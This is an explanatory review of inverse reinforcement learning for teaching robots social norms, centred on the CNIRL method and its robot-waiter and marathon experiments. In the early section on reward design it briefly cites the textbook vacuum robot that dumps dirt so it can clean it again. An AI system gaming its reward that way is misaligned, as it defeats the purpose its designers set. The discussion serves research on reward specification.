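# Learning social norms from expert demonstrations when the context changes

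## Norms, demonstrations and the ways a context can change

A social norm is a shared rule that forbids, permits or requires a kind of behaviour in certain situations. People learn many of these rules by watching others follow them, and researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to teach robots and software agents the same way. The agent observes experts who obey the norms, infers a reward function (a numerical score for situations and actions) that would explain what the experts did, and then chooses its own actions to score well. The inference step is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. The inferred reward function depends on the circumstances in which the experts acted, and an agent in use will eventually face different ones.

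In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020) simulate a robot waiter that has to reach a kitchen in the far corner of a floor of 15 by 15 squares. On the way, it should go to guests who want a drink or a snack and keep clear of those who want nothing. Guests begin to want things at random moments, so the floor plan doesn't determine which guest the robot should approach.

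Physical robots have been given the same task. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) describes a robot waiter that learned suitable ways of approaching people from crowd workers' labels and then adjusted to live feedback. In a study, 21 participants rated the adjusting robot as more enjoyable and sociable than one that kept its pre-trained behaviour. However, the robot learned from judgments about behaviour rather than from expert demonstrations.

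### Why designers turned to demonstrations

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and the agent finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. For the waiter, the designer must choose how many points to add for reaching the kitchen and how many to subtract for disturbing a guest. Guo and colleagues object that the designer would need an exact value for obeying and for violating every norm the robot might meet. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives a driving example. When one car merges onto a crowded freeway behind another, a designer might award +1 for each action that brings their speeds closer together and −1 for each that widens the difference. This reward doesn't account for the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so it needs further tuning.

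A reward that looks sensible can also encourage the wrong behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot maximizes its reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. A robot waiter that earned a point per drink delivered would have a similar reason to pester people.

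*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), a robotics textbook, recommends demonstrations when a human can perform a task more easily or safely than anyone could program it or a robot could discover it by trial and error. Norms fit this description fairly well, since most people could show a new waiter how much room to give an idle guest, but few could state the distance as a number.

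### The basic terms

Work on IRL nearly always models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes step-by-step choice with five parts, (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, which for the waiter are the squares it can stand on. A is the set of actions, here steps in the various directions. T is the dynamics, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. For example, a step north nearly always moves the waiter one square north on a dry floor, but does so less often on a wet one. R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected long-run total reward.

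To keep the inference manageable, researchers commonly compute the reward from features, which are measured properties of a state such as the distance to a guest. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum,

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … ,

where each φ is a feature and each θ a weight, and IRL has only the weights to find. Arora and Doshi recount a well-known application in which IRL recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features; a remote-controlled helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres from the result. The choice of features sets a ceiling on what any agent can learn this way. If no feature registers that two guests are deep in conversation, no setting of the weights will penalise interrupting them.

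Guo and colleagues use "context" to mean circumstances outside the task that determine which norms apply. In the waiter example, the context is what each guest currently wants. They assume that the robot can observe the context and that its actions don't change it. The second assumption is a simplification, because seeing a tray of drinks can make a guest want one. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions an expert took in them. Here, each entry contains a state, a context and an action.

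### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Behaviour cloning uses a demonstration more directly, by copying it. The agent learns to map states to actions, much as an image classifier learns to map pictures to labels. Gammelli and colleagues compare cloning with IRL using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert driver. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, but not what to do at intersections the expert never visited. IRL might find that the expert preferred roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which the robot could look for anywhere. Cloned policies also suffer from covariate shift, in which small errors carry the agent into states the expert never entered. It has nothing to copy there, so it makes larger errors.

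A cloned waiter might learn to bear left after the third table, while an IRL waiter might learn that passing close to an idle guest lowers the reward, and could still apply this after someone has moved the table. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, regard a reward as inherently more transferable than a policy, because a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy useless while the reward behind it still holds. This is the main argument for IRL in this field, but many different rewards fit the same behaviour, and they may favour different actions in other contexts.

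Adopting someone else's reward can also be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee without starting to want it too. This is less of a problem for norms, because the robot waiter is supposed to follow the same rule as a human waiter.

### The noisy expert

To reason backwards from behaviour to reward, the learner needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Perfect optimality is too brittle, because a single careless step by the expert would rule out the true reward. The usual remedy is an expert who mostly picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones:

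P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. As *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) notes, β = 0 gives an expert who chooses uniformly at random, and an infinite β gives one who always chooses optimally.

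Researchers call this expert Boltzmann-rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit the idea to Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008). The 2008 paper applies it to whole trajectories. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the idea. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation in which the formula describes the best an agent can do if it starts out indifferent between its actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good.

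Suppose a human waiter is heading for the kitchen and an idle guest stands on the direct route. The direct route costs 4, a detour costs 5, and β is 1. Treat each route as a single action, with Q equal to minus its cost. If there is no norm about idle guests, the probability of the detour is

exp(−5) / (exp(−4) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.27.

If there is a norm, and disturbing the guest carries a penalty of 3, the direct route costs 7 and the probability of the detour becomes

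exp(−5) / (exp(−7) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.88.

A detour is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if the norm holds as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent observation of a detour multiplies the odds that the norm holds by that ratio. Three detours multiply them by about 35, which raises the robot's probability for the norm from 50% to about 97%. Real systems use the same form of reasoning, but they consider a range of possible penalties and also have to learn that this one applies only when the guest is idle.

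The 97% figure depends on the assumed β. With β at 0.1, the expert chooses almost at random, and the same three detours would raise the probability only to about 61%. The figure also assumes that the waiter is just doing his job and not trying to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expert who wants to teach a robot should, in general, act differently from one who is only performing the task. A waiter who knows that the robot is watching might take an exaggerated detour around the guest to demonstrate the norm, and a robot that mistakes this for ordinary behaviour will infer too large a penalty.

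### Four kinds of change

"The context changes" can mean at least four things, and success at one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

In a *familiar context*, circumstances vary during the task but come from the same distribution as in the demonstrations. Guests at tonight's party ask for drinks at unpredictable moments, as they did at the parties where the robot watched its experts. The robot must still switch between approaching and avoiding, perhaps several times on one trip. Guo and colleagues mean this kind of change when they write of changing contexts.

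A *new context* is a circumstance, or a combination of circumstances, that no demonstration covered. For example, a guest might signal for a drink during the host's speech when none of the recordings included a speech. Familiar circumstances can also combine in new ways. If each guest either wants service or doesn't, five guests make 32 possible contexts and ten make 1,024, so a modest set of demonstrations may miss many of them. Human waiters may have a settled rule for a new context, but the robot has never seen them apply it.

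In a *new environment*, the norm and the guests' wishes stay the same, but the dynamics, the layout, the robot's body or its task changes. For example, someone has rearranged the tables, or the robot has a wider base than the human waiters it watched and cannot fit through the gaps they used. The case for learning a reward rather than a policy is most plausible here, because the robot can plan a new route under the old reward.

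A *changed norm* differs from the one the experts followed in their demonstrations. If they offered drinks only to idle guests and the next host wants every guest offered one, the old demonstrations are evidence for the wrong rule. Sarathy (2019), in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*, argues that norms evolve as agents enter and leave a society, so programming them in beforehand is not enough. A fixed set of demonstrations becomes outdated in the same way. Norms also differ between countries, communities and individual families, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) mention in *LUDIUS*, a benchmark for simulated household robots. They give the robot its household rules explicitly, so it does not have to infer them from behaviour that followed different rules.

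These kinds of change are sometimes hard to tell apart. The sleeping guest in the corner is a new context if human waiters already share a rule about sleepers, but calls for a new norm if they don't.

### The assumption that experts comply

The discussion so far assumes that the demonstrators obey the norms the robot should learn. Guo and colleagues state this assumption and can guarantee it in simulation because they program the experts, but it may not hold for human demonstrators.

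One direct walk past the idle guest multiplies the odds for the norm by about 0.16 and lowers the robot's confidence in it from 97% to 85%. Now suppose that half of the human waiters follow the norm and the other half walk as if it did not exist. The share of detours settles at about 0.57. A robot free to choose any size of penalty will fit that share best with a penalty of about 1.3, although the compliant waiters act on a penalty of 3. On the original floor, the robot scores the direct route at 5.3 and the detour at 5, so it takes the lower-scoring detour and a test there would miss the error. If someone moves a table so that the detour scores 6, the robot walks directly past the guest, while a compliant waiter, who scores the direct route at 7, would usually still take the detour.

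More generally, maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, optimal or not, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Some earlier methods estimate a separate noise level for each demonstrator, but a waiter who ignores the norm may be consistently following a different reward. Kim and colleagues instead set an upper limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal, and keep only the rewards compatible with every limit. Under suitable conditions, this recovers the right set of rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. However, somebody has to supply limits that are loose enough to be true, and it is hard to see who could do that for an unwritten norm.

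Explicit rules have the same weakness. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little propose a learner that treats an action as obligatory in a state until it sees someone act differently there, and then treats both actions as permitted. They assume that all the observed agents follow the same norms, so a single waiter who brushes past idle guests is enough to make the learner drop the obligation. Scheutz and Little also acknowledge that the learner can make the opposite error, because an action that every expert takes may be the best way to do the job rather than a norm.

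Researchers disagree somewhat about how badly a wrong model of the expert distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, agree that someone could construct small biases with that effect, but they also identify assumptions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. This proportional bound helps little here because it is useful when the model is nearly right, and a model that assumes compliance is far from right about a group in which half the members ignore the norm.

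The real share may be lower than half. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports on a driving system that Tesla trained on video from its customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the company's Autopilot software team, said that by Tesla's data only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. According to Musk, Tesla had to train the system specially to obey the sign because regulators insisted. The figure is the company's own, and the system imitated drivers without inferring a reward, but the problem was in the recordings, so IRL would have had it too. Tesla could at least check its drivers against a traffic code, whereas no such code exists for idle guests at a party.

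## Simulated experts: learning which norm applies in which context

A robot waiter cannot rely on one fixed score for each square of the floor, because the right score for the squares around a guest depends on what she wants. Guo and colleagues' method, Context-Sensitive Norm IRL (CNIRL), uses the same demonstrations to learn a separate reward function for each norm and how much weight to give each one in a given context. They tested it with programmed experts, so they knew what compliant behaviour would have been.

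### Norms written by hand

CNIRL grew out of models in which a person writes the norms. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues introduced the normative MDP for software agents that decide whether to sign an electronic contract. Such an agent needs to estimate what the contract is worth and how likely the agent itself is to break the terms, so the normative MDP adds the contract's norms and sanctions to an ordinary MDP. In *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski describe a similar agent that breaks a norm whenever it expects more reward from breaking it than from complying.

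A normative MDP adds a set of norms to the usual five parts of an MDP. Each norm's entry records whether it obliges, permits or forbids, the states in which it applies, and the conditions that switch it on and off. It also records a sanction for violations, the authority behind the norm, and a priority for settling conflicts with other norms. For the waiter, "keep clear of idle guests" would be a prohibition that covers the squares around each guest, is active while the guest wants nothing, and carries a penalty of, say, 3 points.

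With every norm in one model, the number of states explodes. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, could not compute the full model for more than 20 norms on a machine with 128 GB of memory. They therefore split it into modules. Before the robot starts work, their program computes one policy for the task alone and one for each group of norms that can be active in the same state. The reward in each module is the task reward plus the group's penalties:

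Rᵢ(s, a, s′) = R₀(s, a, s′) + Bᵢ(s, a, s′),

where R₀ is the task reward and Bᵢ is zero or negative. At each step, the robot checks which norms are active, looks up the policy for that group and takes one action from it. When somebody adds or changes a norm, the program recomputes only the modules that contain it.

Switching between policies can trap the robot in a loop. The policy for one set of norms may lead it from one square to the next, where a different norm is active and a different policy leads it straight back. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues have the robot check for a repeated state-action pair and, when it finds one, switch to a policy computed for both sets of norms together. In one of their traffic examples, a car heads for a highway, meets a norm about the direction of travel there, and doubles back to another highway, because the module it had been using contained nothing about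 the first highway. Over 50 random trials, the modular agent earned somewhat less reward than the full model, possibly because of such loops.

Both models need someone to say when each norm is active. Krishnamoorthy's master's thesis, *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (2019), partly removes this requirement by learning a decision tree from experiments with people. The tree maps a description of the surroundings to the norms that apply. Location alone isn't enough, since the same task in the same room can call for different norms depending on whether the person there is the owner, a guest or a stranger. But a designer still has to set the penalties. CNIRL is meant to learn from demonstrations both the penalties and the conditions under which each norm applies.

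### Babies, milk and the case against IRL

The party task extends "Grab a Milk", a task from *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018). In that task, a robot has to cross a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are on the floor, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby if it enters that baby's square, but hurts a quiet one. The designer's reward is 20 points for the milk and minus 1 for each other step, regardless of the babies. Under that reward, 48,620 routes are equally good, so the robot has no reason to prefer the ones that avoid the quiet babies.

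Wu and Lin addressed this with ethics shaping instead of IRL. Their method uses recordings of people pursuing any goals to estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each state. The robot loses points for an action that people almost never take if it favours that action more than they do. It gains points for an action that people nearly always take if it favours that action less than they do. The "people" in their experiment were random walkers programmed to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones, each with a probability of 0.95. The trained robot comforted more babies than the walkers did because it could plan a route, while they only reacted to babies next to them.

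They give three reasons for avoiding IRL. It needs recordings of people doing the robot's own task, which are expensive and may come from only a few people. Those people may not know the best way to do the task. IRL also has trouble with norms that depend on the order of events.

A further objection is that the number of states grows exponentially with the context. Guo and colleagues attribute this objection to Wu and Lin, but Wu and Lin don't make it, and the problem doesn't arise in their task, where each baby either cries for the whole trip or stays quiet. It arises when babies can start crying at any moment, a change that Wang, Guo and colleagues made in an early version of CNIRL, described in *Developing Ethical Agents via Context-Sensitive Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen babies who can each be crying or quiet make 65,536 contexts, so a robot that includes the context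 in its state has about 6.5 million states to consider in a room of 100 squares.

CNIRL addresses this problem of size but does much less about the three objections that Wu and Lin did raise. It still needs experts who do the robot's own task and obey the norms while doing it. It also uses only the present state and context, so it could not learn a rule such as "no second drinks until everyone has had a first" unless the state included a record of past drinks.

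### One reward per norm

The model has K + 1 reward functions, one for each of K norms and one, numbered 0, for the task. Each is a weighted sum of features, as in ordinary IRL:

Rₖ(s) = θₖ · φ(s).

The rewards all use the same features φ and differ only in their weights θₖ. The program computes the values Qₖ(s, a) for each reward as if that reward were the only one.

A small neural network, the activation function, takes the state and the context and gives each reward a score. Write gₖ(s, c) for the score of reward k. The scores are never negative and always add up to 1. At each step the robot observes its state and the context, computes the scores, and uses them to average the values:

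Q̄(s, a | c) = Σₖ gₖ(s, c) Qₖ(s, a).

It then chooses an action with the noisy-expert formula, using Q̄ in place of Q.

Suppose the waiter can either approach a guest or pass by. Under the reward for serving her, approaching has a value of 4 and passing by has a value of 2. Under the reward for keeping clear, the values are 1 and 3. If the network scores the two rewards equally, both actions average 2.5 and the waiter is equally likely to do either. If the guest waves and the scores become 0.7 for serving and 0.3 for keeping clear, the averages become 3.1 for approaching and 2.3 for passing by. With β at 1, the probability of approaching rises to 69%.

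In this scheme, a high score gives a norm priority, and the ranking can change from one square to the next. The normative MDP instead used explicit priorities, which a designer assigned to each norm.

### Learning the rewards and the scores together

CNIRL looks for the reward weights θ and the network parameters α that make the demonstrations most probable. Their probability is a product over every step of every demonstration:

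L(α, θ) = ∏ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · p(cₜ) · p(aₜ | sₜ, cₜ).

The three factors are the probability that the last action led to this state, the probability of this context, and the probability that the expert chose this action. Only the third depends on the rewards and scores. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the terms for states and contexts drop out of the gradient.

For the weights of reward k, the gradient at a single step is

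∇θₖ log p(a | s, c) = β gₖ(s, c) [ ∇θₖ Qₖ(s, a) − Σ p(a′ | s, c) ∇θₖ Qₖ(s, a′) ],

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ the expert could have taken. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the gradient of Qₖ is a discounted count of the features the robot can expect to meet after an action. The bracket compares the count after the expert's action with the average count over the actions the model would have chosen. If the expert's action leads to guest 3 more often than the model's choices do, the weight on guest 3 goes up.

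The score gₖ in front determines how much a demonstration changes each reward. If a reward's score is near zero in some context, demonstrations in that context barely change it. CNIRL can therefore sort unlabelled demonstrations by norm.

For the network, the gradient is

∇α log p(a | s, c) = β Σₖ [ Qₖ(s, a) − Σ p(a′ | s, c) Qₖ(s, a′) ] ∇α gₖ(s, c).

The bracket measures how much better the expert's action is, by reward k, than the model's average action. Suppose the expert approached the guest in the waiter example with equal scores. Approaching is worth 4 by the serving reward and the average action is worth 3, which gives an advantage of 1. Approaching is worth 1 by the keeping-clear reward and the average action is worth 2, which gives an advantage of -1. The update therefore raises the score for serving in this context and lowers the score for keeping clear.

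CNIRL is given neither the rewards nor the scores, so it has to learn each using the other. Gradient steps of this kind can settle on a combination that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The learned rewards also may not match norms a person would recognise, because only the averaged values affect the likelihood.

### What the separation saves

A program typically finds the best behaviour under a reward by sweeping through all the states repeatedly, updating the value of each from the values of the states that might come next. One sweep takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The party floor has 225 squares, so a sweep covers 50,625 pairs of squares for each action.

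A party with five guests has 32 contexts. If the context is part of the state, there are 7,200 states and nearly 52 million pairs of states, 1,024 (32²) times as many pairs as before. CNIRL keeps the 225 squares as its states and repeats the sweep once for each guest's reward and once for the task's, so it needs only 6 times the original computation.

| Guests | Contexts | Cost with context in the state | Cost with separate rewards |
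|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 | 64 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 times | 6 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 times | 11 times |

These figures somewhat overstate CNIRL's advantage because they assume that a planner must consider every move from one context to another. The likelihood formula, however, treats each step's context as independent of the one before. If that were true, a planner could average over the next context once for each square, and the computation with five guests would rise by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,024. That growth is still exponential in the number of guests, so CNIRL would keep its advantage at a large party, but with five guests it would reduce computation about fivefold.

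### The cocktail party

In the main experiment, each guest begins to want something at a random step between 0 and 40. The programmed expert goes to the nearest guest in need if there is one. Otherwise it goes to the kitchen and tries to avoid everybody. Guo and colleagues generated 500 expert trajectories of at most 40 steps each.

The features record only whether the waiter is at a particular guest's position and whether it is in the kitchen. The network receives as input whether each guest wants something and how far away each one is, the information it needs to identify the nearest guest who wants something.

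Each "norm" in this experiment covers only one guest. A person would probably describe the expert's conduct with two rules, one for guests who want service and one for guests who don't. CNIRL instead uses a reward for each guest, so it has to learn much the same rule separately for each one. A sixth guest who arrived after training would have no reward, feature or network input.

After every ten training iterations, the researchers sampled 500 trips and counted the waiter's visits to guests who wanted service and to guests who didn't. Visits to guests who wanted service rose steadily. Early on, the waiter also visited guests who didn't want service, but it later learned not to, and by the end its behaviour was close to the expert's. Guo and colleagues suggest that it may have approached everyone at first in order to learn helping. The gradient could also explain this without any such purpose,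 because while the scores are still roughly equal, every demonstration updates every reward, and the expert spends much of its time going to guests.

### The marathon supply car

In the other experiment, the person moves too. A supply car follows a runner along a track 3 lanes wide and 40 units long. The runner is faster than the car and starts 2 units ahead. At each supply location, a tired runner stops for 4 time steps and a fresh one runs past. The car should come to the location if the runner stops there and keep away otherwise. It gets no credit for arriving after the runner has left.

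Each supply location has a feature worth 1 at the location itself, 0.5 within a surrounding area of 8 by 2 units, and 0 elsewhere, so the car can detect the location before reaching it. Guo and colleagues again generated 500 expert trajectories, this time with β = 15, while the learner assumed β = 5. This mismatch is fairly harmless because only the product of β and the values affects the choice probabilities, so the learner can compensate with rewards about three times as large.

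The car eventually helped the runner as often as the expert did, with occasional setbacks during training. The expert never interrupted the runner when it should have left them alone. The car's rate of such interruptions started at zero, rose, and took a few hundred training episodes to settle at a fairly low level. It started at zero because the untrained car had not yet learned to reach the runner. A low rate of interruptions therefore means little unless the car also helps when it should.

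### Against older methods

Guo and colleagues compared CNIRL with three established methods. Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over possible rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL applies the noisy-expert idea to whole trajectories. Maximum-likelihood IRL, like CNIRL, searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, but it has no activation function.

With only one guest or one supply location, all four methods learned to help every time. At the party, all four also learned to leave an idle guest alone, although maximum-entropy IRL did so less well. On the marathon track, neither maximum-entropy nor maximum-likelihood IRL reduced its rate of interruptions, whereas CNIRL never interrupted the runner during training. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the activation function, which lets CNIRL distinguish the two situations.

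That may be right, but the paper doesn't specify which features the older methods were given, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the algorithm. A single reward computed only from the car's position is the same for a tired runner and a fresh one, whatever algorithm fits it. To distinguish them, the older methods would have required features that combine position with need.

With five guests or five supply locations, maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood IRL took too long to run, leaving only Bayesian IRL to compare with CNIRL. At the party, the two did equally well, both learning the task from 200 demonstrations. On the marathon track, with 500 demonstrations each, CNIRL learned to help while interrupting fairly rarely, and Bayesian IRL helped less often. Bayesian IRL's rate of interruptions never changed because its car hadn't learned to catch up with the runner. With 100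 demonstrations, CNIRL did worse than with 500, but still better than Bayesian IRL.

As predicted, the time per iteration rose exponentially with the number of guests or supply locations for all three older methods, and linearly for CNIRL. Bayesian IRL was still faster than CNIRL at the sizes tested, because its planning procedure needs less computation. Guo and colleagues expect CNIRL to catch up as the numbers grow, which is very likely given the two growth rates but is an extrapolation. For the five-guest party, Bayesian IRL was as accurate as CNIRL and took less time per iteration, so the evidence that CNIRL behaves better comes from the marathon.

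### Planning as if the context will last

CNIRL assumes that the robot can observe the context but not affect it, and that the context keeps the same distribution over time. The first assumption is hard to reconcile with the party. The expert always goes to the nearest guest in need, so if guests still wanted service after getting it, the expert would never leave the first guest it served. Either serving a guest ends the need, in which case the robot's action changes the context, or needs end on their own. Guo and colleagues don't specify which.

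This hardly affects the likelihood, because the probability of the next context contains no reward weights or network parameters and would drop out of the gradient even if it depended on the robot's actions. But it makes the planning worse. Each Qₖ is the value of following reward k for the rest of the trip, so when the robot averages these values using the current scores, it acts as if the guests who want something now will keep wanting it and nobody else will ever ask for anything.

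At the party, this ignores useful information. A guest who has asked for nothing by step 20 has an even chance of asking by step 30, since the starting times are spread evenly up to step 40. A good human waiter might therefore stay near a group of guests who haven't had a drink yet. The CNIRL waiter instead goes to the kitchen as soon as nobody needs it, and turns back if someone waves.

The experiment couldn't have shown this to be a fault, because the programmed expert doesn't look ahead either and also goes to the kitchen whenever nobody is asking. An expert who anticipated requests would be harder to learn from. If such a waiter stood beside an idle guest, CNIRL could explain this only by the guest's present state, and might infer a reward for standing next to idle guests.

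Wang and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that people mostly act on what they perceive, as when they help someone in trouble, and don't constantly predict future contexts. This is reasonable for responding to a crying baby, but less convincing for jobs where doing well partly depends on being in the right place beforehand.

Short-sighted switching can also trap an agent in a loop. With the modular normative MDP, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues needed a special check to get their robot out of loops. CNIRL also changes its plan whenever the scores change, so it might loop too. Its random element should eventually break any loop, but the agent could waste many steps first. Guo and colleagues don't discuss this problem.

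### Averaging rewards and averaging values

The paper is also inconsistent about what it averages using the scores. In its formal definition, the robot follows the best policy for the averaged reward, Σₖ gₖRₖ, or for the single reward with the highest score. But the choice formula and both gradients average the optimal values Qₖ. Averaging rewards and averaging values would be equivalent if the robot's later behaviour were fixed, because the value of a fixed plan is a sum of rewards. But the optimal plan is different for each reward, so the two methods can give different results.

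Suppose two guests, Ada and Ben, both want service, and each one's reward has a score of 0.5. Ada's reward gives 10 for reaching Ada and 6 for reaching the kitchen. Ben's gives 10 for reaching Ben and 6 for reaching the kitchen. The trip ends when the robot reaches Ada, Ben or the kitchen. The robot is at a junction where one way leads to the kitchen and the other to a hallway, where it can then go to either guest.

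If the robot averages the rewards, reaching Ada is worth 5, reaching Ben is worth 5 and the kitchen is worth 6, so it goes to the kitchen. If it averages the optimal values instead, it chooses the hallway over the kitchen. The hallway is worth 10 under Ada's reward, because the robot would go on to Ada, and 10 under Ben's, because it would go on to Ben, so its average value is 10. But the robot can go to only one of them, and reaching either guest has an average reward of only 5.

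When β is 1, the robot takes the hallway 98% of the time under one rule and 27% under the other. In general, the average of the optimal values is at least as high as the optimal value of the averaged reward, and it is higher whenever the robot would later go in different directions under different norms.

Correcting the formulas to average rewards would be easy, but running the result would take a lot more computation. CNIRL solves one planning problem for each reward and then averages the answers. Averaging the rewards first would require a new plan whenever the scores changed. For five guests, that means at least one plan for each of the 32 contexts, instead of 6 in total. Choosing only the highest-scoring reward avoids both the error and the extra computation, but then the robot can't weigh one norm against another.

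The discrepancy disappears when one score is close to 1, which may well have been the case for the learned scores because the party expert serves one guest at a time. It would matter more when several norms apply at once, which is when one would want a weighted average.

### Only familiar contexts

Guo and colleagues conclude that CNIRL learns norm-compliant behaviour "under changing contexts". But in both experiments the same random process generates the training and test contexts, so the results support this conclusion only for contexts like those in training.

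The demonstrations probably covered almost every context. At step 20 of a five-guest party, each guest has a 50% chance of having developed a need. If needs last once they begin, all 32 combinations are equally likely at that step, and 200 demonstrations would include each one about six times on average at that step alone. Guo and colleagues argue that CNIRL doesn't need demonstrations of every combination because it considers only the context relevant to the active norms, but they did not test this with fewer demonstrations than contexts. Wang and colleagues had left the question of how many demonstrations the method needs to future work, and it is still open.

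A direct test would remove from the training data every moment when, for example, guests 1 and 2 both want service, and then measure how the waiter behaves when they do. The waiter might do well, because the network receives each guest's status separately and could learn a pattern that extends to the missing combination. But no demonstration would correct the network's scores for that combination, so it might also split them in a way that serves neither guest. The same test applies to methods that compute reward weights directly from a description of the context.

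The experiments also use the same floor plan, track and norms as the demonstrations. The researchers compared only behaviour, although with programmed experts they could have compared rewards too. That would have caught any wrong reward that happens to fit familiar parties.

Guo and colleagues presented CNIRL at a robotics conference in August 2020, and nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension since. The later paper *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* also represents context-specific norms as a reward function, but its learner gets instructions and feedback on its own actions. People used both without prompting when they taught norms to a simulated robot. Deane and Ray's *Symplex* (2025) combines imitation of experts with exploration and learns norms as short, readable constraints that can have exceptions. The code for CNIRL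 is public, and the test with guests 1 and 2 would require little more than filtering the training data.

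## Setting the weights of learned norms in a new context

When the host of a party begins a speech, a robot waiter may already have learned everything it needs about serving guests and keeping clear of them. It may only have to change the balance between the two. CNIRL makes such changes through its scores, but its network learns the scores only from contexts in the demonstrations. Several other methods also build a total reward from parts learned beforehand:

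R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a).

A part might represent a norm, one expert's conduct or a value such as safety, and its weight w is a single number. If the parts are still right in the new context, the robot needs only m new weights, one for each part, instead of a new reward function.

Some behaviours cannot be produced by any choice of weights. For example, a waiter that serves only the terrace earns 10 under the terrace guests' reward and 0 under the hall guests' reward. Serving only the hall earns the reverse, and going back and forth earns 4 under each. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, going back and forth always has a weighted score of 4, while the better of the other two options scores at least 5. The waiter will therefore never choose to go back and forth, even if the host would prefer that compromise.

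A designer who accepts this limit can keep the old weights in the new context, compute new ones from a description of that context, or have the robot ask someone.

### Keeping the old weights

Fairness is a convenient test case for reusing weights, because the same measures of fairness apply to many kinds of decision. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study programs that sort people into two classes, such as those with high incomes and those without. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions for different groups. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people who really belong in the positive class. These goals can conflict with each other and with accuracy, so the reward expresses a balance:

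R = w₁ · accuracy − w₂ · (gap in positive predictions) − w₃ · (gap in true positive predictions).

Each decision is a one-step MDP in which the state is a person's record and the action is a prediction. The algorithm starts with a random classifier and compares it with the expert on 12 measures of accuracy and fairness. It then finds the weights that best separate the expert from every classifier trained so far, trains a new classifier on those weights, and repeats until even the best weights barely separate the expert from the classifiers. This took fewer than 15 rounds.

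The learner's data include each person's true class, which the expert didn't know when deciding. Without a correction, the algorithm would treat the expert's mistakes as deliberate. Blandin and Kash therefore force the learned classifier to decide the same way whatever the true class is. Norm learners face the same problem whenever they see more than the expert did. For example, a waiter who walks past a waving guest may not have noticed her, even though the learner did.

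The experts were four standard fairness algorithms. In one test, the program learned weights from decisions about incomes in Massachusetts and used them to train classifiers for Mississippi, a much poorer state. Their results were generally closer than a cloned classifier's to those of experts trained on Mississippi data, especially when the expert put fairness ahead of accuracy. In another test, the program used weights learned from income data to train classifiers for house prices in Boston, where it had no demonstrations. For the two experts whose goals were among the 12 measures, the classifiers behaved much like experts trained on the housing data. Cloning couldn't be tried in this test because the two datasets describe different things.

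The weights carry over because "a gap in positive predictions" means the same thing for incomes and houses, whereas CNIRL's features, such as being at guest 3's position, have no meaning at another party. But the experiment also guaranteed that the old weights would suit the new data, because it used the same algorithm as the expert for both datasets. People might want a different balance for house prices than for incomes, and this method would not detect the difference.

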